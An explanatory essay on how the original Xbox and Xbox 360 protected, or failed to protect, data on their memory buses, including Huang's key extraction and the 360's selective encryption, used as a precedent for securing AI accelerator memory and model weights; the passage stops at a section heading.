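# Memory encryption in game consoles as a precedent for AI accelerators

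## Memory encryption, game consoles and AI accelerators: the basics

In memory encryption, a processor scrambles data with a secret key before writing it to separate memory chips, and unscrambles it when reading it back. Anyone who taps the wires between the chips finds only ciphertext. The idea grew out of efforts to stop software piracy. Henson and Taylor (2013), in *Memory Encryption*, date the first patents to 1979 and note that early work mostly aimed to stop people from stealing program code.

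Some game consoles have used memory encryption since 2005, when Microsoft released the Xbox 360. The people most likely to attack a console are its buyers, who can open the case and tamper with the hardware. AI accelerators, the processors that train and run large AI models, hold data far more valuable than a game. Yet their fast memory is unencrypted, because their makers assume nobody will probe inside the sealed package that contains the processor and its memory. Whether the consoles' experience should make accelerator makers reconsider depends on what the consoles protected, how attackers got past the protection, and whether encryption could keep up with chips that move data many times faster.

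The Xbox 360 encrypted executable code in memory but left the data that games shared with the graphics processor in plaintext because, as icode4.coffee's *Hacking the Xbox 360 Hypervisor Part 2* explains, the graphics processor could not decrypt it. Most of the encrypted memory also had no check against tampering. Microsoft reserved that check for a small region around the console's most privileged code, which Anonymous Hacker (2007), in *Xbox 360 Hypervisor Privilege Escalation Vulnerability*, describes as both encrypted and hashed. On the later Xbox One, the processor decrypted each game and then stored it in memory encrypted under a different key, according to 3mdeb's *Platform Security Summit 2019 impressions. Part 1* (2019). The common claim that consoles encrypt their memory is therefore imprecise, especially for graphics data, which is the part of a console's memory that most resembles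 what an accelerator holds.

### Between the processor and its memory

A processor can usually hold some megabytes of data on its own chip. A game needs hundreds of megabytes or more, and a large AI model can need hundreds of gigabytes. The rest must be stored in separate memory chips (DRAM), and the processor fetches it in small blocks called lines, typically 64 bytes each.

Where those chips sit matters a good deal to an attacker. In a server, they usually sit on modules that plug into sockets. Many consoles use GDDR, fast graphics memory soldered to the circuit board beside the processor. The largest AI accelerators use HBM (high-bandwidth memory), stacks of memory chips that sit in the same package as the processor, so the wires between memory and processor never reach the circuit board.

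Designers of memory encryption generally trust only the processor chip and assume that an attacker may control everything outside it. In *Guarding Against Physical Attacks*, a talk on the design of the Xbox One, Chen (2019) says that the processor cannot trust anything it reads from DRAM, just as it cannot trust anything it reads from the hard drive.

An attacker on the path to memory can read the data that passes and can also tamper with it. *Hardware Mechanisms for Memory Authentication* (Elbaz, Champagne and colleagues, 2009) distinguishes three kinds of tampering: substituting a made-up block, moving a genuine block to a different address, and replay, which means putting an old block back at the address it came from.

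The usual tool is an interposer, a circuit that the attacker places between a memory module or chip and its socket. Huang (2002), in *Keeping Secrets In Hardware*, sketched one for ordinary PCs, with a programmable chip that would supply harmless code while the machine ran its checks and malicious code the rest of the time. Verifying a program's digital signature as it loads does not stop this attack, so the processor has to check the data again each time it comes back from memory.

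### One line of memory, attacked four ways

Suppose a game stores the player's balance of 500 coins at address 40. The processor encrypts that data using a secret key and the address, then writes the result, say 7QX2, to memory.

An attacker who reads the line sees 7QX2 and, without the key, cannot turn it back into 500. If he alters it to 7QX3, the processor decrypts it to noise. He cannot control the noise, but the processor cannot detect the error and uses the noise as data. This can still be harmful. Asad, McClurg and Woodhead (2026), in *AMD SEV-SNP*, a primer on AMD's protection for cloud servers, point out that corrupting the right data structure can crash a system or push it into a state that an attacker can exploit.

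Next he copies 7QX2 to address 72, where the game stores another player's balance. This fails too, because the processor decrypts the line using both the key and the address, 72, and again gets noise. If the designers had used only the key, the second player would now have 500 coins.

Finally, he records 7QX2 and spends the coins. The processor writes a balance of zero, which encrypts to M4KD. He then puts 7QX2 back. The key and address are both right, so the line decrypts correctly and the player has 500 coins again.

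Encryption protects memory from being read. Memory authentication, also known as integrity protection, is meant to detect the other acts. In its common form, the processor computes a short check value from the ciphertext, the address and a secret key, and stores it next to the data. An attacker without the key cannot compute a valid check value for 7QX3, and the check value for address 40 is not valid at address 72, so the processor detects both the altered line and the moved one. It does not detect the replay, because the attacker can put back the old line together with its old check value.

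To stop that, the processor needs to know which version of the line is the latest. It can give each line a counter that goes up by one at every write, and mix the counter into both operations. In the formulation of Hua, Umar and colleagues (2020), in *MgX*, with slightly different letters:

C = P ⊕ AES(K₁, A‖n)

T = H(K₂, C, A‖n)

P is the plaintext, C the ciphertext, A the address, n the counter, and T the check value. AES is a standard cipher, and H is a keyed hash function. The operator ‖ joins two numbers end to end, and ⊕ combines two strings bit by bit, giving 1 where they differ. The cipher turns the address and counter, rather than the data itself, into a string of random-looking bits called a pad. The processor can compute the pad while the data is still on its way from memory, which hides most of the delay.

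If the designers leave out the check value, this fast method lets an attacker make a precise change to the data without knowing the key or the original value. Say the stored number is 5, or 0101 in binary, and the pad is 1100. The ciphertext is 1001. If an attacker flips the first bit to make it 0001, the processor decrypts that to 1101, which is 13. *Memory protection challenges*, by Branco and Gueron, two engineers with long experience of these designs, warns against relying on encryption alone.

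| What the attacker does | Encryption under key and address | The same, plus a keyed check value | Counters in both, with a trusted reference on the chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads the line | Sees ciphertext, but can spot repeated values | Sees ciphertext, but can spot repeated values | Sees ciphertext that changes at every write |
| Alters the line | Produces noise, which the processor accepts | Processor detects it | Processor detects it |
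| Moves the line to another address | Produces noise, which the processor accepts | Processor detects it | Processor detects it |
| Replays an old line | Succeeds | Succeeds | Processor detects it |

Definitions of "authentication" vary. Elbaz and colleagues reserve the word for the strictest case, where the processor can verify that the data at an address is what it last wrote there, which includes replay protection. Products often provide less than this, so replay protection is worth checking separately.

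### Repeated values, counters and hash trees

The "repeated values" in the table come from deterministic encryption, in which the same data at the same address always produces the same ciphertext. Each time the balance returns to 500, 7QX2 appears on the wires again, so someone watching learns that the earlier value has returned. If they can also make the program write values they already know, they can build a dictionary that matches ciphertexts to values.

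This weakness has had practical consequences on servers. In 2025, researchers disclosed two attacks, TEE.fail and Battering RAM, that used an interposer between a server's memory modules and their slots. Both targeted trusted execution environments (TEEs), hardware-protected areas meant to keep code and data secret even from the machine's owner and operator. *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) identifies deterministic encryption as a major root cause of both attacks. Intel once sold consumer processors in which the ciphertext changed at every write, but it discontinued the design, partly for performance reasons.

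The performance problem starts with storing the counters. Intel's design used a 56-bit counter for every 64-byte line, which, according to Hua and colleagues, adds 11% to both storage and memory traffic. An attacker can also replay counters kept in external memory by restoring the old data, check value and counter together, so that they all match. Keeping the reference values on the processor chip would prevent this, but they take up too much space. Elbaz and colleagues calculate that one gigabyte of memory would need 128 megabytes of on-chip storage for counters, or 256 megabytes for a hash of every line.

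A hash tree solves this problem. The processor hashes the lines (or their counters) in groups, then hashes the results in groups, and continues until one value remains, the root. Only the root has to stay on the chip. To check a line, the processor recomputes the path from that line up to the root and compares the result with the stored root. The two will differ if an attacker has put back old data at any level of the tree.

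One gigabyte contains about 16.8 million lines, so a tree that joins two branches at each step has 24 levels, and one that joins eight has 8. Each level can require another trip to memory, although processors avoid most of these trips by keeping recently verified parts of the tree on the chip. According to *SecScale* (2024), protecting more memory requires more counters and a deeper tree, which makes checks slower. Better designs have improved speed more than they have reduced storage. *Fault Attacks on Encrypted General Purpose Compute Platforms* (2016) cites a 2007 redesign of the tree that cut the average slowdown from 12.1% to 1.8%, while the storage it needed fell only from 33.5% to 21.5%.

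Data that never changes takes much less overhead to protect. Elbaz and colleagues observe that read-only data has no older version for an attacker to put back, so the address can replace the counter. Program code is mostly read-only once loaded, at least until the system reuses that memory for something else. The same is true of an AI model's weights while the model is answering questions.

### The owner as attacker

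Console makers take these measures because of how they earn money. Huang describes the original Xbox as hardware that Microsoft sold at a loss and paid for out of game sales, so owners who ran copied games cost the company money. Owners who cheated online spoiled the service for everyone else. Two console researchers say in Help Net Security's *Inside console security* that vendors design consoles primarily to lock the system down against its user, and worry less about attacks on the user's data.

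Such an owner usually wants to run code that the manufacturer has not approved, and memory encryption blocks only some of the ways to do that. Software running inside the processor has to set up the keys and choose which memory gets which protection. Anyone who controls that software can make the processor decrypt the memory for them.

The first code a chip runs is its boot ROM, which the manufacturer fixes in silicon and cannot update. In a typical design, each piece of software verifies the next before starting it, from the boot ROM up to the games. On some consoles, this chain includes a hypervisor, the most privileged software layer, which limits what the operating system and games can do. Free60's *Hypervisor* describes the Xbox 360's hypervisor as responsible for encrypting and decrypting memory and enforcing the restrictions on access to it.

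A mistake in a boot ROM is permanent. Prado's *Breaking the console* gives the example of the Nintendo Switch, where a flaw in the first processor's boot ROM left every console with that chip permanently open to attack. Security engineers call this kind of attack a class break, because once found, it works on every device of the same kind. Even flawless code can fail, because an attacker who holds the hardware can try glitching. This means briefly disturbing the chip's voltage, clock or reset line in the hope that the chip skips or corrupts an instruction, ideally the one that would have rejected the attacker's software.

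### Model weights and the servers that hold them

An AI model consists mainly of its weights, the numbers that training adjusts to make the model perform well. Training a leading model is very expensive, but copying its weights is not, and anyone with a copy can run the model on suitable hardware.

The weights sit in the accelerator's memory because the accelerator needs them constantly and they do not fit on the processor chip. A model with 70 billion weights at two bytes each takes up 140 gigabytes. As Hua and colleagues describe, for each layer of a neural network, the accelerator fetches the layer's inputs and weights from external memory, combines them, and writes the outputs back. A thief on that path could steal the weights by reading them, without altering or replaying anything. Encryption protects against this without check values or trees.

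Accelerators usually work inside servers, which have a different security model from consoles. In AMD's design, the hypervisor, which protects a console from its owner, is the suspected attacker, because it belongs to the cloud company and the data belongs to a customer. Before sending any secrets, the customer checks an attestation, a statement that the chip signs about its own identity and software. Asad and colleagues state explicitly that the model assumes whoever physically hosts the machine will not put devices on the memory bus or glitch the chip. Console designs assume that the person who has the machine might do so. AMD's defence against replay, a table recording which virtual machine owns each page of memory, is aimed at a malicious hypervisor and does not cover an attacker with an interposer.

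NVIDIA extends this kind of protection to its accelerators in a mode it markets as Confidential Computing. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes encryption on the link between the server's main processor and the accelerator, and on the links between accelerators. The accelerator's package is the physical barrier protecting the weights in its own memory.

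## The original Xbox: a secret key read off an unencrypted bus

The designers of the original Xbox, which Microsoft released in November 2001, also relied on a physical barrier where they could have used encryption. Each time the console started, a secret key crossed its circuit board unencrypted, over a connection they thought was too fast for anyone to tap. Andrew Huang, then a doctoral student at MIT, recorded the key about three months after launch.

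### What the security had to protect

In slides for a conference in August 2002, Huang estimated that Microsoft lost $100 to $200 on every console. Internet News' *NVIDIA, Microsoft Settle Xbox Fight* gives a loss of about $100. Microsoft earned about $7 on each game from another publisher, and three to four times as much on its own games. Huang estimated that an owner had to buy about 20 games, or more than $1,000 of software, before Microsoft broke even. His figure of 20 games looks slightly high on his own assumptions. With one Microsoft game for every two from other publishers, Microsoft would earn an average of $12 to $14 a game, or $230 to $280 on 20 games, which is more than the $200 loss.

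He used these figures to decide that the console needed enough security to ensure that owners bought roughly $1,000 of games, or $200 of online services, over its lifetime. This modest goal allows for a console that experts can break, as long as most owners find it easier to pay for games. Huang wrote in his 2003 book *Hacking the Xbox* that most owners would not even open the case. But the reasoning only works if each owner has to repeat the expert's work.

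### A secret in 512 bytes

The Xbox was close to an ordinary PC, with a standard Intel processor and two main NVIDIA chips, the northbridge and the southbridge. The northbridge contained the graphics processor and connected the Intel processor to memory. The southbridge handled slower parts, such as the disk drives and the flash chip that stored the operating system. The console did not encrypt its main memory.

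Because anyone could replace the flash chip, Microsoft put the first code to run in 512 bytes of read-only memory inside the southbridge. This code prepared the hardware, then decrypted the bootloader using the RC4 cipher and a 128-bit key. The bootloader decrypted the operating system, which checked the signature on each game.

The flash chip also contained startup code that looked genuine but used the wrong cipher and keys. Huang realised the real code was elsewhere when he overwrote this version and the console still started. He took it for a decoy. Steil (2005) concluded in *17 Mistakes Microsoft Made in the Xbox Security System* that it was an old draft that Microsoft's build tools had included by accident. Steil belonged to the Xbox Linux Project, a group that wanted to run its own software on the console.

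The processor had to execute the hidden code, so the southbridge sent it all of that code, including the key. The data travelled to the northbridge over a link called HyperTransport, and from there to the processor over the processor's bus. Microsoft's engineers had considered the risk of eavesdropping on memory and, as Huang explains in his paper, wrote the code so that the key never reached the memory chips, but they did not protect the two links. Steil notes that the processor would have been the ideal place for the secret, since nothing would then have crossed a visible wire, but Microsoft would have had to pay for a custom processor. A former Microsoft employee confirmed that the developers thought nobody could eavesdrop on HyperTransport.

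### Choosing which wires to tap

Huang considered five ways to obtain the code. The prices and signal counts below come from his paper, his book and *bunnie's adventures hacking the Xbox*, a web log he kept under his nickname.

| Route | Connections needed | Clock speed | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the southbridge silicon under a microscope | None | n/a | About $10,000 for a specialist laboratory |
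| Use the processor's debug port | A few | n/a | Microsoft had disabled it with a connection under the processor, and Intel kept the commands private |
| Tap the memory bus | 128 for data, plus address and control | 200 MHz, two transfers per cycle | Four adapters at about $600 each, and the key might never appear |
| Tap the processor bus | About 100, including 64 for data | 133 MHz | Too many wires to tap without disturbing the signals |
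| Tap HyperTransport | 10 signals (20 wires) in one direction | 200 MHz, two transfers per cycle | Commercial analysers cost over $25,000 |

Huang chose HyperTransport even though it was faster than the processor bus, because it had about a tenth as many signals. Every extra wire took time to solder and added to the risk of ruining the board. The layout also helped, because the wires ran side by side at even spacing and Microsoft had printed labels next to some of them. Huang had at first expected the link to run at 400 MHz, but he measured 200 MHz.

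### The tap board

The tap was a small circuit board that Huang designed and ordered over the internet for $33. One edge had bare copper lines spaced to match those on the Xbox. He shaped that edge with a belt sander, glued the board in place at an angle and soldered the matching lines together. A chip on the board converted the HyperTransport signals into a form his recording equipment could accept.

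He recorded them with an FPGA, a chip whose circuits the user can reconfigure, on a board he had built for his doctoral thesis. The FPGA's rated speed was too low for the link, so he had it convert the incoming data into a stream four times as wide and a quarter as fast, and he adjusted the timing of the first few circuits by hand. The FPGA could store only a short stretch of data at a time, so he restarted the console repeatedly, recording a later stretch each time, until he had the whole startup sequence.

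The recording showed data without addresses, so he had to piece the code together by hand. To find the key, he wrote a program that tried every run of 16 consecutive bytes in the recording as an RC4 key. Decrypting the bootloader with a wrong key produces noise, in which all byte values are about equally common, while the right key produces code, in which some values are much more common than others. One position in the recording gave a clearly uneven distribution, and the 16 bytes there were the key.

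Huang's paper reports that the work took three weeks of spare time and around $50 per board. The $50 excludes the FPGA board he already had. His slides give a fairer figure of $50 to $100 to fabricate a purpose-built tap with its own FPGA.

### One key for every console

Every Xbox contained the same key, so, as The Register's *MIT grad student shows how to read Xbox security key* put it, "if you've got one, you've got them all". RC4 is symmetric, so the key that decrypts a bootloader can also encrypt a new one. The console checked the decrypted bootloader only for a fixed number near the end, and anyone who had read the hidden code knew that number. With one recording, Huang had learned enough to write startup software that every Xbox then on sale would accept, which made this a class break.

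Using the result took far less skill than obtaining it. Microsoft had left connections on the circuit board so its factories could load and test software, and hobbyists used them to attach add-on boards called modchips. Steil reports that early modchips needed 31 wires and later ones only nine. Some needed no soldering and took minutes to install.

This undermines the economic reasoning behind the design. Microsoft needed to protect around $1,000 of sales per console, but an attacker had to pay for the bus tap only once. Huang estimated that there were almost ten million Xboxes in 2003, so even if he had bought the $25,000 analyser, it would have cost a quarter of a cent per console. He concluded that a security system should make it uneconomical to defeat even once, and that breaking one console should not make the others easy to attack. Giving each console its own key would have helped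 with the second requirement, though one tap would still have exposed the startup code they all shared. That code had serious flaws, and by May 2002 another hacker, known as visor, had found a way to take control of the console without the key.

Microsoft responded by changing the key and adding a hash check on the bootloader, which meant scrapping thousands of finished southbridge chips. Slides for Steil's talk of the same title quote a statement, evidently from NVIDIA, attributing a write-off of Xbox chips to new security code introduced "by way of the MIT hacker". NVIDIA wrote off $21 million that quarter, including $7 million for Xbox chips. Game Developer's *Nvidia Posts Smaller Q2 Profit* (2002) attributes the total to obsolete products and excess inventory, while The Register's *Nvidia takes Xbox write-off hit* (2002) links the Xbox share to weak sales. The $7 million is therefore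 best read as an upper limit on what the key change cost NVIDIA.

The new version was broken about two weeks after the revised consoles appeared. According to Steil, members of the Xbox Linux Project grounded one processor pin, a leftover from 1980s PCs, which made the processor start from the flash chip instead of the hidden code. Their own software then copied the hidden code out over a slow connection, so they did not need to tap a bus. Encrypting HyperTransport would not have stopped this attack, because the processor itself was reading out the secret. The new hash check was also flawed, because the group could alter a jump instruction in the bootloader without changing the hash. Microsoft decided that replacing the chips a second time would cost too much.

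### Huang's objections to encrypting every bus

Huang did consider encrypting all the connections between chips, and in 2002 he advised against it for three reasons: power, reliability and performance.

He estimated that encrypting the bus would raise the power needed to drive it more than tenfold, because HyperTransport was active well under 10% of the time and a good cipher would keep the wires changing almost constantly. He also warned that one wrong bit, even in an idle moment, could corrupt large blocks of data until the two chips resynchronized. Encryption and decryption would add delay as well.

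The first two objections apply to a link that carries one continuous encrypted stream, even when there is no data to send. Memory encryption usually works on each line separately, so the bus can stay idle between transfers and a wrong bit normally damages only one line. The delay remains, though designers can hide much of it. Microsoft evidently came to accept the delay for some data, since it encrypted executable code in the memory of its next console. The first Xbox had a simpler obstacle, which was that its standard Intel processor had no circuit for decrypting what arrived on its bus.

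Huang preferred digital signatures. Microsoft would sign the startup software with a private key, and the console would hold only the public key, which cannot sign anything, so an eavesdropper would find no secret to steal. But he also saw that an attacker could change data on the same bus. A device attached to HyperTransport could push current against the real signal at a precise moment and alter one byte of the processor's first jump instruction, making the processor jump to the attacker's code before any signature check.

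Altering code in main memory was another way to get around signatures. In his May 2002 paper, Huang suggested that the console could make such tampering harder by regularly hashing the important code in memory. By August he had sketched a memory interposer, which he called "Snoop-RAM", that would defeat these checks. It would swap clean code for altered code and copy the plaintext passing through it to a second card. He expected it to be fairly cheap to make and most effective in PCs with standard memory sockets. Researchers attacked servers through similar sockets in 2025. The Xbox's memory chips were soldered down, but Huang did not think this ruled out tampering. He mentioned a rumoured attack on Sony's PlayStation 2 that altered the contents of its fast memory while the console was running.

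### How long speed and pin count held

Huang's main lesson was that a fast bus is not enough defence on its own, because cheap prototyping services and FPGAs let "even poor students" build a tap. HyperTransport's speed deterred most people. Steil writes that no affordable logic analyser could follow the link at the time, and that Huang had MIT's equipment and unusual expertise. But every console held the same key, so Microsoft needed to deter everyone. Huang committed to the approach in late January 2002 and had the key in February. FPGAs fast enough for the link were scarce and expensive when he started, but a basic one cost well under $100 by the time he wrote his book.

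His method also shows why a bus's total bandwidth is a poor measure of how hard it is to tap. An attacker has to keep up with the speed of each wire, but can then split the data into slower streams. If the same data crosses the bus repeatedly, he can also record it in pieces. An AI accelerator fetches the same weights repeatedly as it answers questions, so a thief with access to the wires could record them in pieces too.

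The number of wires was a stronger deterrent. Huang avoided both wide buses, although this is weaker evidence than it seems, because a narrow link carried the same secret and the key might never have appeared on the memory bus. He also rejected the debug port, and nobody used it to read the secret ROM until a project by the security firm RET2, described in *jtag hacking the original xbox 2023* (2023). RET2's researcher removed the processor and soldered a custom board underneath it that passed about 150 signals straight through and brought the debug connections out to the side. He then attached a debugger and read out the whole ROM. Five of the boards cost $20 plus shipping, and debuggers that had once sold for $9,000 or more now cost $25 to $75 second-hand.

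The two decades in between are weak evidence of how long the obstacle could have held, because people had easier attacks and little reason to try this one. RET2 also only had to pass the 150 signals through undisturbed, not record them at full speed. An accelerator's memory connection is more like the wide memory bus that Huang left alone than the narrow link he tapped. The Xbox is therefore good evidence against relying on speed for protection, but it doesn't show how much protection a very wide bus provides.

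## The Xbox 360: which parts of memory were encrypted and authenticated

Microsoft commissioned a custom processor from IBM for the Xbox 360, so this time it could keep its secrets inside the chip. A security engine between the processor's cache and the wires leaving the chip could encrypt and authenticate memory. Microsoft used both features for the hypervisor, encryption alone for other code, and neither for most data.

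### Two chips sharing one memory

The processor and the graphics chip shared 512 MB of GDDR3 memory. *Xbox 360 System Architecture*, a set of slides presented in 2005 by Microsoft engineers Andrews and Baker, gives its bandwidth as 22.4 GB/s. According to Beyond3D's *Bandwidths and Interconnects*, the memory connection was 128 bits wide, and the graphics chip also served as the memory controller. Everything the processor read from memory therefore passed through the graphics chip, then crossed a second bus that carried up to 10.8 GB/s in each direction.

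An eavesdropper could tap either connection, but the security engine was at the processor's end, so encrypted data stayed encrypted on both. Huang had read the first Xbox's key from a link between two chips. The new arrangement prevented anything Microsoft chose to encrypt from being read this way.

Most of what outsiders know about the engine comes from patents and reverse engineering. Microsoft filed five related patent applications on 27 August 2004, about 15 months before the console's release. *System and method for applying security to memory reads and writes* (Morais, 2010) describes the circuits in detail. Andrews, who presented the console's hardware, was another of the inventors, so the patents are a good guide to what Microsoft intended, though they do not prove what it built. Ryan Miceli, the security engineer who writes icode4.coffee, reverse engineered the engine by analysing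 the hypervisor's code and running tests on a modified console.

### Three ways to reach memory

The address used for each memory access determined how the processor protected it. In Morais's design, an address has 42 bits, but only the lower 30 identify a location in memory. Of the 12 spare bits at the top, one turns on encryption and another turns on the check against tampering. The same location therefore has several addresses, each with different protection. An anonymous disclosure posted to the security mailing list Bugtraq in 2007 describes the finished console as working this way.

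System software sets the spare bits in the page table, which maps each block of addresses to a location in memory. Morais and Andrews (2008) patented the use of these bits to select memory protections in *System and method for using address bits to signal security attributes*. The processor already has to consult the page table, so it doesn't need a second lookup to learn which protection to apply. The spare bits never leave the chip, so the signals on the address wires don't reveal whether the processor checks a particular line of memory.

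Miceli found three combinations in use, which he calls pathways.

| Pathway | Encrypted | Checked for changes | What it held |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protected | Yes | Yes | The hypervisor |
| Encrypted | Yes | No | Operating system and game code, plus some security data that the hypervisor shared with the operating system |
| Unprotected | No | No | Graphics, sound, game data and the operating system's ordinary data |

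The shared security data included lists of revoked software and the state of the operating system's random-number generator. The hypervisor ran with the page table switched off, so the table could not set the spare bits in its addresses. According to the Bugtraq post, a special register instead added a fixed offset to those addresses, which moved them into the encrypted and checked range.

Free60's *Hypervisor (old notes)* records that early hackers found the same division when they copied out memory through the console's network adapter. Nearly all the code was encrypted, and the data was readable. When they read memory through a debugging interface instead, everything was in plaintext, presumably because the processor had decrypted it.

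A balance of 500 coins would normally have been in the unprotected part of memory. An attacker with access to the memory chips could have overwritten it directly, without needing a replay attack. Microsoft's patents mention cheating in multiplayer games, but their example is a player who changes the game's code.

The hypervisor also offered three functions that let a game reserve a block of encrypted memory for its own data. Miceli guesses that Microsoft intended them for cryptographic keys, but does not know whether any game used the functions.

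### How the processor encrypted a line

The Xbox 360 moved data in lines of 128 bytes. In Morais's main design, the engine splits a line into eight blocks of 16 bytes and encrypts each one separately:

Cᵢ = AES(Kᵢ ⊕ T(K_G, A), Pᵢ), for i = 0 to 7

Pᵢ is a block of plaintext and Cᵢ is the matching ciphertext. The processor generates the eight keys Kᵢ when the console starts. A is the line's 35-bit address, which includes the 12 bits that never leave the chip but omits the seven that only pick a byte within the line. T is a Toeplitz function, which multiplies A by a grid of secret bits derived from another key, K_G. T needs only very simple circuits, so the processor can easily give every line its own AES keys.

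Miceli found that the finished console mixed four things into the encryption.

| Ingredient | When it changes | What it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| A key made at start-up | At every boot | Reusing ciphertext recorded before a restart |
| A different key for each pathway | Between protected and encrypted memory | Passing off ciphertext from one pathway as data from the other |
| The line's address | Every 128 bytes | Moving a line to another address |
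| A 10-bit whitening value | Each time the hypervisor allocates a 64 KB page as encrypted memory | Putting back what the page held before, until values start to repeat |

The first Xboxes shared one key, but the start-up key was different on each Xbox 360. An attacker who managed to extract an Xbox 360's memory key could use it only on that machine and only until the next restart.

The whitening value protected memory that the system reused. Suppose a game loads code into a page, unloads it, and then loads other code in the same place. With only the first three ingredients, an attacker who had saved the old ciphertext could write it over the new code, and the processor would decrypt it correctly. Because the whitening value is different the second time, the old ciphertext decrypts to noise.

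The hypervisor chose the values using a counter for each 64 KB page, which started at zero and went up by one at every allocation. After 1,024 allocations, the hypervisor had used every possible value once, and from then on it picked them at random. The processor probably carried the value inside the address. The term "whitening value" does not appear in the patents, but two of the 12 hidden address bits are switches, which leaves ten, exactly enough for 1,024 values.

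This was a very compact form of the counter described earlier. The hypervisor's table used two bytes per page, or 16 KB for all 512 MB of the console's memory. A 56-bit counter for every 64 bytes, as Intel later used, would have taken up 56 MB.

The saving came from counting allocations instead of writes. While a page stayed allocated, its encryption was deterministic, and an attacker could replay an old line within that page. This mattered little for code, which rarely changes once loaded. Ten bits also allowed only 1,024 possible ciphertexts per boot for any given data at a given address, and Miceli used this in an attack he published in 2025.

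Ordinary code had no check value, but the way Morais's design applies AES gave it some protection against tampering. The engine runs the data itself through AES instead of combining it with a pad, so flipping one bit of ciphertext scrambles a whole 16-byte block, which holds four of the processor's instructions. Miceli reports that altering the ciphertext gave him no control over the plaintext, and that trying random changes until 16 chosen bytes appeared was not feasible. An attacker without further tricks could therefore crash the console by altering encrypted code, but could not choose what it ran.

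### The check on the hypervisor

The hypervisor needed a stronger guarantee because the graphics chip and the southbridge could both write to any location in memory, and the processor's read-only page protections did not apply to them. Miceli observes that the hypervisor wrote to encrypted memory but almost never acted on data read back from it. He concludes that Microsoft knew other software could alter that memory.

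In Morais's design, the engine keeps a check value on the processor chip for each protected line of memory, and raises a security exception if a line read from memory does not match its check value. An attacker cannot restore an old check value on the chip, so the hypervisor was protected against replay without a hash tree.

The check values took up space on the chip, so they had to be short. A Toeplitz function that turns N bits into M bits needs a key of N + M − 1 bits. Morais specifies a 1,039-bit key for a line of 1,024 bits, which makes the check value 16 bits long. *System and method for using address bits to form an index* (Morais and Andrews, 2006) also gives a length of two bytes.

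Fifteen address bits select where the engine stores each value. That allows for 32,768 values, which would take up 64 KB on the chip and cover 4 MB of memory, or 0.8% of the total. An archived copy of Wikipedia's *Xenon (processor)* lists 64 KB of on-chip memory, which is weak evidence by itself but matches the calculation. The hypervisor probably used only a fraction of the 4 MB, since the hackers' notes on Free60 tentatively list its size as 256 KB.

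With a 16-bit check value, a random change to a line has a 1 in 65,536 chance of passing. Intel (2026) now offers a 28-bit value for each line on some of its chips, which lowers the chance to about 1 in 268 million. The shorter value was more defensible on a console than it sounds, because an attacker could not see the stored values and, if each wrong guess forced a restart, the keys would change before the next guess.

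### Which algorithms are documented

People often describe the Xbox 360's memory protection as AES-128 with a fast hash. Both parts are plausible, but neither is an official specification. Morais calls AES the preferred cipher but allows others and gives no key length. The console's behaviour fits AES, which encrypts 16-byte blocks. Miceli's method relies on the first 16 bytes of a line encrypting the same way whatever the rest of the line contains, which points to a block size of 16 bytes or less.

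It is less certain which hash the console used. Morais describes a Toeplitz function, while Microsoft's *System and method for using address bits to affect encryption*, filed on the same day, uses part of the output of SHA-1, a standard hash function. The two patents also derive the encryption keys differently. SHA-1 would need at least 160 sequential steps to process a line, whereas a Toeplitz circuit can work on all the bits at once, so it would delay a processor waiting for its next instruction much less. Miceli calls the check values CRC checksums, which are also fast to compute, and the Bugtraq post says only that the memory is hashed.

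The four ingredients and the three pathways rest on firmer ground, because Miceli had to get them right for his attack to work.

### Why graphics data stayed in plaintext

Only the processor had a security engine, so the graphics chip, the southbridge and the audio hardware could not decrypt anything. Miceli gives this as the main reason data was unencrypted by default. A game might pass any block of data to one of these devices, which had to be able to read it.

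Microsoft could have moved the engine into the graphics chip, beside the memory controller, where it would have served every device. But then the bus between the graphics chip and the processor would have carried plaintext, including the hypervisor's code, and an attacker could have tapped it much as Huang had tapped HyperTransport. Microsoft could instead have added a second engine in the graphics chip, but the two chips would have had to share keys, and the new engine would have needed to decrypt up to 22.4 GB/s, about twice what the processor could read.

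Some graphics data moved much faster than that. Andrews and Baker list 10 MB of memory, embedded with the graphics chip, that held the image being drawn and had a bandwidth of 256 GB/s. They note that the graphics chip could also read directly from the processor's cache. Data in the cache was already decrypted, so anything the graphics chip read from there must have crossed the processor bus in plaintext.

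Microsoft risked little by leaving graphics data unprotected. A buyer who copied textures out of memory got pictures from a game he probably already owned, and they did not help him run pirated software. Microsoft encrypted the code because it enforced the console's rules, and also authenticated the hypervisor because it enforced those rules on the rest of the code. On an AI accelerator, protecting the bulk data matters more than protecting the code, because that data includes the model's weights. The Xbox 360 offers no example of encrypting such data.

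### What the selective design saved

The protection added almost no traffic to the memory bus, because ciphertext is the same length as plaintext and the check values stayed on the processor chip. Authenticating all 512 MB of memory this way would have required 8 MB of check values on the chip, eight times the size of the processor's main cache.

A hash tree would have moved most of that burden into ordinary memory. Microprocessor Report (2006) describes SecureBlue, a security engine that IBM began offering to chip designers a few months after the Xbox 360's release. IBM put the tree's memory overhead at about 14.2%, some of which was for error correction. On the Xbox 360, that would have taken 73 MB from the memory that games used.

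IBM estimated that a SecureBlue engine built for minimum performance would occupy about 2.5% of a chip. This is the closest available figure for the chip area of the Xbox 360's engine, but the two designs may be quite different. CDRinfo's *New Encryption Chip From IBM* mentions Microsoft's console among the projects of IBM's custom chip unit but does not make clear whether the console contained SecureBlue. IBM also said that SecureBlue produced different ciphertext each time a program wrote the same data to the same memory address, which the Xbox 360 did not do.

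Even so, the engine had to keep up with a processor that could receive 10.8 GB/s, which is 675 million 16-byte blocks a second, or one about every five cycles of its 3.2 GHz clock. Morais proposes either eight AES circuits working in parallel or a single circuit that starts on each block before finishing the previous one. The single circuit would need less space but take longer to finish each line.

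Delay is the hardest drawback to quantify. Morais warns that security has to be fast because it could affect every line that leaves the cache, but gives no figure in cycles. IBM said SecureBlue had a minimal effect on memory speed but declined to estimate it because too much depended on the chip's design. Microprocessor Report complained about the lack of benchmarks. On the Xbox 360, the delay affected only the processor, and only when it needed encrypted code or data that was not already in its cache. The graphics chip read its textures with no decryption delay.

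## Attacks on the Xbox 360, 2007 to 2025

Pirates could run copied games on the Xbox 360 without defeating its memory encryption. *Modern Game Console Exploitation* (DeBusschere and McCambridge, 2012) recounts that hackers almost immediately wrote new firmware for the console's disc drive that made it accept the copies. A copy had to match the original exactly, so its signatures remained valid and the processor ran it like any other game. The people who attacked the processor wanted to run software that Microsoft had not signed, such as Linux. To do so, they had to take control of the hypervisor or the code that started it.

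### The King Kong exploit

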